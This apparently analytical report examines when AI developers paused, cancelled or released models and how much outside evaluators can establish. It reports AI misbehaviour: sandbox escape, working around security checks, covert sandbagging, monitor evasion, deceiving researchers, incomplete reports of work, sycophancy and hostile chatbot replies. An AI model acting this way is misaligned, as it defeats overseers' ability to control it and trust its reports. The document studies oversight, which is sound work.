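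Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law pointed to two public sets of test questions. These might have missed HH's gushing, since much of the early research on sycophancy examined whether a model changes its answer to match a user's opinion. But a vague warning from an expert is often most useful for deciding what to test next, and the testers could have written a hundred prompts containing bad business plans and reckless decisions, then compared HH's replies with GG's. Users already had a working model, so the delay would have done little harm.

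### What OpenAI has changed since

On 2 May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including those involving personality, hallucination and deception, as reasons to block a launch, based on qualitative signals or rough measurements, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give spot checks more weight, add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, announce even subtle updates, and in some cases run an opt-in "alpha" phase to get direct feedback from users before launch.

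Measurement has improved most clearly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports an offline sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of responses from early A/B tests and found that it had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. This corrects the flaw in the April test, because OpenAI was now measuring sycophancy as well as whether people liked the model.

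These figures compare GPT-5 with a model that OpenAI knew to be sycophantic, and the A/B figures are relative, so readers cannot tell how much sycophancy remained. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as a reward. If it used a similar scoring method for the tests, it repeated the April mistake in a milder form, because a model can learn to avoid the flattery that the scoring detects and keep the kinds it misses.

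OpenAI later extended the testing to emotional distress. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that work with more than 170 mental health experts made responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards 65 to 80 per cent less common. In July 2025 Georgetown Law had complained that OpenAI offered only high-level summaries of its fixes and gave nobody else a way to verify them. Some outside evidence now exists. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 much safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o and faces at least 13 lawsuits alleging that the model caused harm.

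Those studies show that the models improved, but not that a tester's doubts can now stop a launch. In 2026 OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after staff encountered failures that its evaluations had missed. But those failures were concrete unwanted actions, which are much easier to act on than a feeling about tone. It is harder to find a case in which OpenAI held back an update because testers disliked the model's personality. The opt-in alpha is also hard to trace, as OpenAI's account of sycophancy testing for GPT-5 covers offline evaluations and A/B tests but does not mention an alpha.

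The commercial pressure behind the April decision continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The April update showed that a company's goals of giving honest answers and gaining daily users can conflict.

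### Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the complaints before launch

A rule that lets testers block a launch works only if their reports reach the people who decide. Microsoft had trouble with this in February 2023, when it released a preview of its Bing search chatbot, which was built on OpenAI's technology. Within days users were publishing hostile and bizarre conversations, including one in which the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney and that it loved him.

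Users in India had apparently seen the same behaviour months before. *You are irrelevant and doomed* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, in which a user quoted insults from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney. Fortune, which published the article, could not verify the quoted replies, but they resembled the later replies. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020.

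This warning was much more specific than "slightly off", since the user had copied out what the chatbot wrote, but it went to the wrong place. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, reports that a customer service representative on the forum did not understand the post and asked whether it concerned Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for web services, wrote after the launch that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without complaints of this kind. He later conceded that his team seemed to have missed some reports.

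Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) is hard to reconcile with his first statement, since it describes months of work to fix aggressive responses that dated back to November. Perhaps the engineers tuning the model knew about complaints that the executive did not. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers before the launch.

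Microsoft also reported reassuring satisfaction figures for Bing, with 77% of users approving after a week of the preview, which had testers in more than 169 countries. Yet the company found that very long chats could confuse the model and change its tone, and it soon capped their length. If most people asked Bing only a few questions, a high approval rate was compatible with a serious fault in long conversations. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Microsoft had been testing an earlier version on ordinary users, and at least one of them had reported the problem on Microsoft's website.

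## When has early evidence delayed or stopped a release?

Users or testers noticed something wrong before the GPT-4o update and the Bing preview, but the companies launched them anyway. In 2026, early evidence led OpenAI to withdraw one model from its own staff, slow work on another, and drop the planned launch of a third. Anthropic also kept a model off general sale.

### The long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff

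In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and a limited group inside the company used it under monitoring. On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that the same model had repeatedly taken unauthorised actions and that its existing tests had caught none of them.

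OpenAI once entered the model in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It told the model to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. Under the contest rules, entrants submit on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those rules instead. It spent about an hour getting out of its sandbox to do so, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but rival contestants had already read it, and six later record entries cite the method. The harm was small because only a research result got out, but OpenAI could not recall it, just as it could not recall published weights.

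On another task the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and worked around a security check that blocked it. It was open about this in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning.

OpenAI did not publish how often such incidents happened, and a few cannot establish a rate. But no rate was needed, because OpenAI had been relying on the sandbox to keep the model's work inside the company, and one escape was enough to show that the sandbox could not do that.

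OpenAI paused access. Before restoring it, the company wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, which earlier models did badly. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of steps can add up to something a user would never approve even when each step looks harmless. The monitor can pause the work and ask the user to check it.

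To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The model does not behave identically each time, so a replay without misbehavior may only mean that it did something else. One of the misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. The result was mild partly by luck, because the command timed out before it ran.

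OpenAI then restored access for a limited group. On 20 July it said that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since doing so "several weeks ago". It gave no dates for the pause. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* puts the GitHub incident at least ten weeks before the disclosure, so no later than about 11 May. The pause therefore probably lasted weeks rather than months.

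### GPT-6 Astra and the threshold OpenAI could not rule out

OpenAI was preparing GPT-6 Astra, which would become the most capable model it had released widely. On 7 August, after internal evaluations, it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and said it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

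OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold in advance. A model meets it if, without step-by-step human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-defended real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In early August, OpenAI's evidence did not show that Astra could do this, but it left the possibility open, and OpenAI treated that as enough to slow down.

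By 1 September OpenAI had firmer evidence and concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known weaknesses into working attacks. Because the answers may have been in the training data, OpenAI built a private version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Security experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both.

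OpenAI released Astra two days later, even though the evidence that it was dangerous had become stronger in those four weeks. A Critical rating calls for stronger safeguards but does not forbid a release, so the decision depended on separate evidence about whether Astra would refuse dangerous requests and stay within its instructions.

Most of that evidence was good. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI backed up those refusals with separate filters and monitored for actions that users had not authorised. It also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, with very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks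 that staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Many of OpenAI's checks work by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Astra had more control over this reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating statements. When testers told Astra to do badly on an evaluation, it could do so undetected. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting the company's monitors.

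OpenAI's defence was that it had instructed the model to evade in these tests, and that in ordinary use Astra broke rules less often than its predecessor. That is a reasonable answer if the worry is a model that oversteps while trying to be helpful. It is much weaker if the worry is a model that deceives for its own purposes, because monitors then matter most and good behaviour on tests means least. On 9 September, six days after the release, the company added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. This caution applies directly to the zero in the cheating test.

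OpenAI launched Astra in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that a limited set of organisations got the model on 3 September, and that paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers and planned to give customers on its Daybreak Blue programme access later.

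The release came 27 days after the August warning. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of that time was delay, because the company had not announced an earlier release date.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, held back in September

At the end of September, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. People expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal testing the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and acted beyond the tasks they had given it. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites The New York Times for the same decision and says the model did not meet safety standards.

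OpenAI's own description was milder. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company said GPT-6.1 was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. Deceiving researchers and describing its work poorly might be two accounts of the same model's behavior, but a reader would judge them very differently. The statement gives no figure, so it does not show how far GPT-6.1 fell short or what score would have been enough.

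OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. On 26 October it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a different model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra. The addendum has sections on respecting warnings and avoiding deceptive interactions with users. On 17 November, about seven weeks after the news of the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

The evidence for the replacement was mixed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the new system card. On most alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what its users and developers intend, GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of noticing that it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

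Leaving out obstacles is close to one of the faults OpenAI had named in GPT-6.1. It may be less severe in GPT-6.2, but these comparisons do not settle that because they are with GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. They suggest that the working standard was "roughly as good as the last release", which would be a lower standard than OpenAI's September statement implied. Mowshowitz thinks even that is too generous, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, so an equal score means the company is losing ground. He seems right about the direction of the effect, though nobody can say how large it is.

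### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic also relied on what it had learned before launch when it decided in April to keep Claude Mythos Preview off general sale. Its June release of Claude Fable 5 depended on added safeguards. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch.

As with GPT-6 Astra, the worrying ability remained, and the company added more safeguards around it. This approach is harder to apply to a fault such as GPT-6.1's, because a filter that blocks customers' dangerous requests cannot make a model report honestly on its own work.

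### What it took to pause, and what it took to resume

Incidents during staff use stopped the long-running model. The release of GPT-6 Astra slowed because test results came close to a limit written in advance. GPT-6.1 Astra was stopped because of its behaviour in internal tests, judged against a standard that OpenAI has described only in general terms. A tester's remark that something felt off does not appear to have stopped any of these models on its own. A year earlier, the unease of staff who tried the GPT-4o update was not enough to stop it either.

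Incidents are easier to interpret than remarks or scores. A file that has appeared on a public website against instructions, for example, is very difficult to explain away. But incidents also have the most serious drawback of the three, because the unwanted event has to happen first.

Thresholds can work before anything has gone wrong, as the Astra case shows, but they cover only the dangers somebody thought to write down. The long-running model had passed the evaluations that existed when staff began using it, and no written limit required OpenAI to withdraw it. OpenAI was already rewriting its rulebook in August, and by September it had added an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it.

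In each of OpenAI's cases, the company paused a model on evidence too thin to prove the model dangerous. In a further example, on 20 September, a model in training that was supposed to have no internet connection used a configuration error to reach the web and contacted an outside chatbot. (One syndicated report dates this to 2 September, but that conflicts with OpenAI's own count of days.) OpenAI contained the incident but still stopped training and running all of its most capable models.

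The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these, tightened its networks and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service they probed, and that OpenAI will keep its ban on internet access during frontier training until it considers its safeguards adequate.

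It makes sense to require more evidence for resuming than for pausing, because a needless pause delays the company's work by some days and can be ended at any time, while a mistaken resumption can lead to a model getting into another company's computers. For the same reason, a developer should be willing to pause over something that turns out to be nothing. A record with no false alarms would suggest that its threshold for pausing was too high.

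OpenAI gathered the evidence for each restart itself and decided alone whether it was enough. Three weeks after training resumed, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Their findings show that the company's own 11-day search had not found everything, but they do not prove that restarting on 1 October was wrong, since any search of a large system will turn up something.

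The evidence for resuming also tends to come from tests based on past incidents. OpenAI replayed the long-running model's old failures, and it tested Astra on a copy of the Hugging Face incident. Such tests are the best way to find out whether a known fault is gone, but they are much less informative about the next fault, which will probably come from a situation nobody has tested yet. Even a thorough replay would not have covered the model that got onto the internet on 20 September, because it got out through a mistake in a different system's settings.

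### Did outside pressure set the timing?

A less flattering explanation for these decisions is that OpenAI paused when an incident had embarrassed it or officials were watching, and resumed when its rivals were about to pull ahead. The test results would then be reasons it gave afterwards.

The withdrawal of the long-running model fits this explanation badly. The public did not know about the incidents, no law required OpenAI to act, and it said nothing for at least ten weeks. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that the company had slowed its own research by taking down "a well loved system". Outside pressure might explain the date of the disclosure, which came one day before OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but it cannot explain the pause itself.

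The evidence on Astra is more mixed. OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face incident and held back its largest training run until 28 August while it set stricter security requirements, so a public incident caused part of the delay. The finding about Astra's cybersecurity ability came separately, from tests of the model, which was not involved in the break-in. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay. The government was designing a process for reviewing new models that same week, which gave any developer a reason to look careful. Officials had asked for the limited preview of GPT-5.6 in June, but nothing suggests that they ordered Astra's delay.

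Competition could have mattered most in the choice of release date. Astra came out in the same week as new versions of the leading models from Anthropic, Meta and Google, and two days after OpenAI named it Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The big developers launched models so often in 2026 that almost any date would have fallen close to some rival's event, so the timing is weak evidence of commercial pressure. A company lowering its standard as a deadline approached would be better evidence, but nobody can check for that because OpenAI did not say beforehand what results Astra or GPT-6.2 would need.

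The shelving of GPT-6.1 is the hardest case for a cynic to explain, because the company had commercial reasons to launch. But the decision came just after the September escape, when the company also had reason to avoid another scandal. It had released GPT-6 Astra early that month and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna models a week before the cancellation. Holding back an update loses a company little business when customers have only just received the previous one. The same test results might have had less effect on a company whose newest model was a year old.

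Anthropic has argued that competition should influence these decisions. In February 2026 it withdrew a promise to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, reasoning that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, this "could result in a world that is less safe". This is a serious argument against a long, one-sided halt in development, but a poor one against the pauses described here, which lasted from 11 days to a few weeks. A company can also keep developing models without selling all of them, and two months later Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale.

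The companies' own findings explain the pauses better than outside pressure does, except for the August training pause, which followed a public incident. The timing of the restarts is harder to explain, and commercial pressure may well have influenced it.

### Cancellations that nobody hears about

We cannot tell from these cases how often early evidence stops a release, because developers have no duty to tell the public about models they drop before announcing them. The GPT-4o engineers discarded most of the versions they built, and nobody calls those cancelled releases, although some may have had faults as bad as GPT-6.1's. GPT-6.1 became a public case partly because OpenAI was already planning a launch month and newspapers found out.

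The law does little to fill the gap. According to Transformer, California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report regularly to a state office on the risks of using their models internally. An earlier draft would have made those reports public, but legislators dropped that requirement after companies opposed it. SB 53 also sets no minimum for what a report must contain. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, said there is "no way to know from the outside" what developers are filing. Even the Hugging Face break-in may not have counted as a reportable incident.

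The known cases are probably not typical. A company is more likely to describe a pause that makes it look responsible, or one that outsiders were about to discover, than a pause that it ended early for a bad reason. Most of the examples here come from OpenAI, which could mean that it paused more often than its competitors or that it wrote more about its pauses. If outsiders took fewer published pauses as a sign of safety, a company that hid all of its problems would look the safest.

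## How much can outside evaluators establish before launch?

Most of what the public knows about paused and cancelled models comes from the companies that built them. Outside evaluators are the main check on those accounts, because they test some models before release and can publish at least some of their findings. In a few days, an evaluator can often find a way around a model's safeguards or show that it can do something dangerous. It is much harder to show in that time that a model has no serious fault, which is what a developer most wants to know before a launch.

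Outside evaluators specialise in different areas. METR tests how well models carry out long tasks without human help, Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and SecureBio covers biology and biosecurity. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, acknowledges that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, so both developers' deadlines and a shortage of qualified people limit the testing.

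### What evaluators receive

Evaluators may receive an early checkpoint or a nearly final one. OpenAI said in its survey answers, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

Some checkpoints have weaker safeguards than the version customers will use. OpenAI (2026) explained in August that certain outside cybersecurity tests deliberately lower the safeguards to measure the model's underlying ability. This is sensible because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to, and somebody may later find a way past the refusal. But a model with weaker safeguards is also more dangerous to test. In the same post, OpenAI disclosed incidents at two testing partners in which models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of the test.

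Evaluators sometimes get information as well as a model. OpenAI shared sensitive information with METR for its evaluation of GPT-5, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this in the report and said no other report on its website had needed such approval. According to Stan Ventures's summary of OpenAI's policy, the company checks drafts only for proprietary or risky material, and evaluators' pay, in money or subsidised computing, never depends on their results. Readers see only the approved version and cannot confirm this. They can read a report more cautiously when the evaluator discloses who approved it, as METR did.

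### How long evaluators get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen, collects the access times disclosed in system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the research and miclchen made spot checks and corrections, so individual entries could be wrong. The list covers only tests with a published length and ends in April 2026. The table below gives a selection, with the approximate number of weekdays in each access window.

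| Model and release | Evaluator | Reported access | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days with an earlier checkpoint | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks; first checkpoint on 10 July | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK institute | Early snapshot from 22 September | 5 at most |
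| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks; first checkpoint on 4 November | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days from 13 November | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2 to 3 days of red-teaming | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Checkpoints on 24 and 26 January; length not stated | 8 at most |
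| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April, two checkpoints | 6 |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, says testing a substantially novel system often requires 20 business days or more. The evaluators' own forum has an interest in longer access, but its figure matches the EU code's. No test in the table clearly reaches 20 business days. METR's work on GPT-5 comes closest, and after GPT-5 the longest window is ten weekdays, half the code's figure. A short outside window does not by itself breach the code, because the 20-day figure is not specific to outside evaluators and a developer's own team can do much of the testing.

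METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint four weeks before release, which would make 20 weekdays if its access lasted until launch. It delivered preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. A longer test that ran until launch day would leave the developer no time to act on the results before release.

Developers can reasonably object that most new models are not "substantially novel". An evaluator that tested the previous model already has the test questions and software, and may need only a few days to run them again. Rerunning old tests works for a fixed benchmark, but is much less useful for finding kinds of faults those tests don't cover. The number of testers matters too. More than 70 experts from Microsoft's AI Red Team spent several weeks on GPT-5, far more labour than a small non-profit could supply. However, Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and is not an independent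 evaluator.

### Finding nothing

Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and another two days later, and it has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it decided not to formally assess the model. Anthropic reported that decision in the system card and released the model on schedule.

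Apollo could have run the tests it already had and reported the results. If they had shown nothing, the system card could have included the accurate statement that Apollo had found no scheming, and most readers would have taken it as reassurance.

A clean test result is evidence about a model only if the test would probably have found the fault had it been there. Suppose an evaluator has three working days to find out whether a model hides its mistakes during jobs that take it a week. The evaluator cannot watch even one such job to the end, so the accurate report would be "we could not have found it", and a developer should treat this as no evidence in either direction.

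Evaluators can make their results easier to interpret by stating which faults their tests could have caught. An even better method is to train a copy of the model to misbehave in a known way and report whether the test detects it. This takes time and deeper access than an API usually gives, so evaluators with little time are the least able to do it.

The downside of Apollo's restraint was that Opus 4.6 went on sale without a formal assessment of scheming from Apollo. An evaluator has little leverage to ask for more time if the developer can launch whatever the result, or without one.

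### Testing one version and releasing another

METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 than the one OpenAI released, and the UK institute had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Relying on earlier versions is hard to avoid because the final version may exist for only a few days before launch.

The mismatch between the tested and released models matters less for capabilities than for behavior. An early checkpoint that can already break into a well-defended computer is strong evidence that the finished model can too, since developers seldom train an ability away by accident. Evidence about refusals, honesty or tone is much less reliable, because late training and last-minute filters target those behaviors. OpenAI's arrangement for o3 suggests a compromise in which evaluators examine an early checkpoint in depth, then repeat a small part of the work on the launch candidate to see whether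 the results still hold.

Evaluators and developers can interpret a test result differently when the tested version of a model differs from the released one, as happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, a Turkish news report, the model solved the UK institute's most advanced cybersecurity test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of computing time. The institute had expected the test to stay useful for months. It published the result on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI released the model. OpenAI responded that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released version had tighter safeguards.

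Both can be right. The institute measured what the model can do with few safeguards in place, which matters because safeguards sometimes fail. Its result does not show how often an ordinary customer could get that help. Measuring that would take a separate test of the released version, with people trying hard to get past the safeguards.

### When a finding changes a release

Evaluators' findings do lead to changes, more often to a model's safeguards than to the decision to launch it. In April 2026 the UK institute found a weakness in GPT-5.5's protections against cybersecurity misuse, and OpenAI changed the safeguards in response. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the final configuration then blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules) in OpenAI's own external red-teaming. But the institute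 could not run the tests it needed to check that configuration itself.

Outsiders took part in the final red-teaming, though OpenAI ran the campaign, so Transformer's conclusion that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release is slightly too strong. But as with OpenAI's replays of past incidents, blocking known attacks is weak evidence about new ones. The institute had just found a weakness, so it was the obvious group to look for others.

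CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, and a possible way for Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the patches. Their findings describe the system as it stood on 21 July, so they cannot show what OpenAI's own search in September missed.

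In both cases the evaluator found a fault and the developer reported fixing it, but the evaluator did not verify the fix. Retesting would take much less time than the first test because the evaluator already knows what to look for. A developer could reserve the last day or two of the evaluator's booked time for this.

Evaluators with early access can also miss problems. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer, but later found two security vulnerabilities in the released product, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

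Sometimes an outside result adds a warning without changing the release. In OpenAI's own test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-6 Astra never cheated. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the UK institute, using different tests, found that Astra still took out-of-scope actions in a minority of cases, including simulated attacks on software suppliers, even when the task spelled out its limits. The results don't contradict each other, but anyone who had read only OpenAI's would have underestimated the risk. The best argument for using outside evaluators, even when their time is short, is that they write their own tests and that a single finding of misbehaviour counts however briefly they looked.

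### Access that depends on goodwill

None of these evaluators can require a company to share a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK institute has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. In September 2026 that goodwill looked unreliable. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, and noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

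The reason was at least partly political. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, but had now dropped the request. By November the institute was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. A missing evaluation may therefore reflect a dispute between governments, rather than a developer hiding a bad result or an evaluator seeing no need to test.

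### Evaluators inside the company

Even with longer access to a nearly finished model, outside evaluators would miss some dangers. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend on a company's procedures and monitoring as much as on the model, and that models may recognise a test and behave differently. It proposed embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company with the same access as employees.

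Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes a September proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to give third-party evaluators permanent access so they can verify safety measures. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named its first four assessors. Apollo has the largest role that OpenAI has described in detail, with six people working inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had set out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence, and the pilot tests OpenAI against them:

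- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- the model never attempted it during internal use;
- monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, for this work, Apollo will see relevant code and data, the rewards and available reasoning from training runs, and intermediate checkpoints that it can query directly. A tester with an ordinary API account could not examine the first claim, because the evidence for it is in the training records.

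The other three have narrower jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (working out what a model is doing from its internal activity), will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

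OpenAI keeps considerable control over what outside evaluators can see and publish. It selects the employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. It can withhold information for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold or redact information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

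Apollo Research did win one important right, the freedom to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". It can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, and how a redaction weakens a conclusion. METR and Redwood lacked this right in their summer pilot. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, but the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had cut. Under Apollo's terms, readers can at least tell whether Apollo found nothing or OpenAI did not let it look.

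### Is this what OpenAI promised?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scope was very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). She added that employees help outside researchers find blind spots, but that only two of the four groups seemed able to interview them. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

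Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI made similar complaints. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. On his Substack, thezvi, Mowshowitz noted that the stated grounds for the firings involved sharing information in an outside safety collaboration, which could make remaining staff more careful about what they tell an assessor. The three researchers may have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point.

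Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) It also described an earlier investigation, of the Hugging Face incident, in which only three researchers spent six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often missing key details, wrong or overconfident. If evaluators don't have time to read the files a company opens to them, they have less access than it appears.

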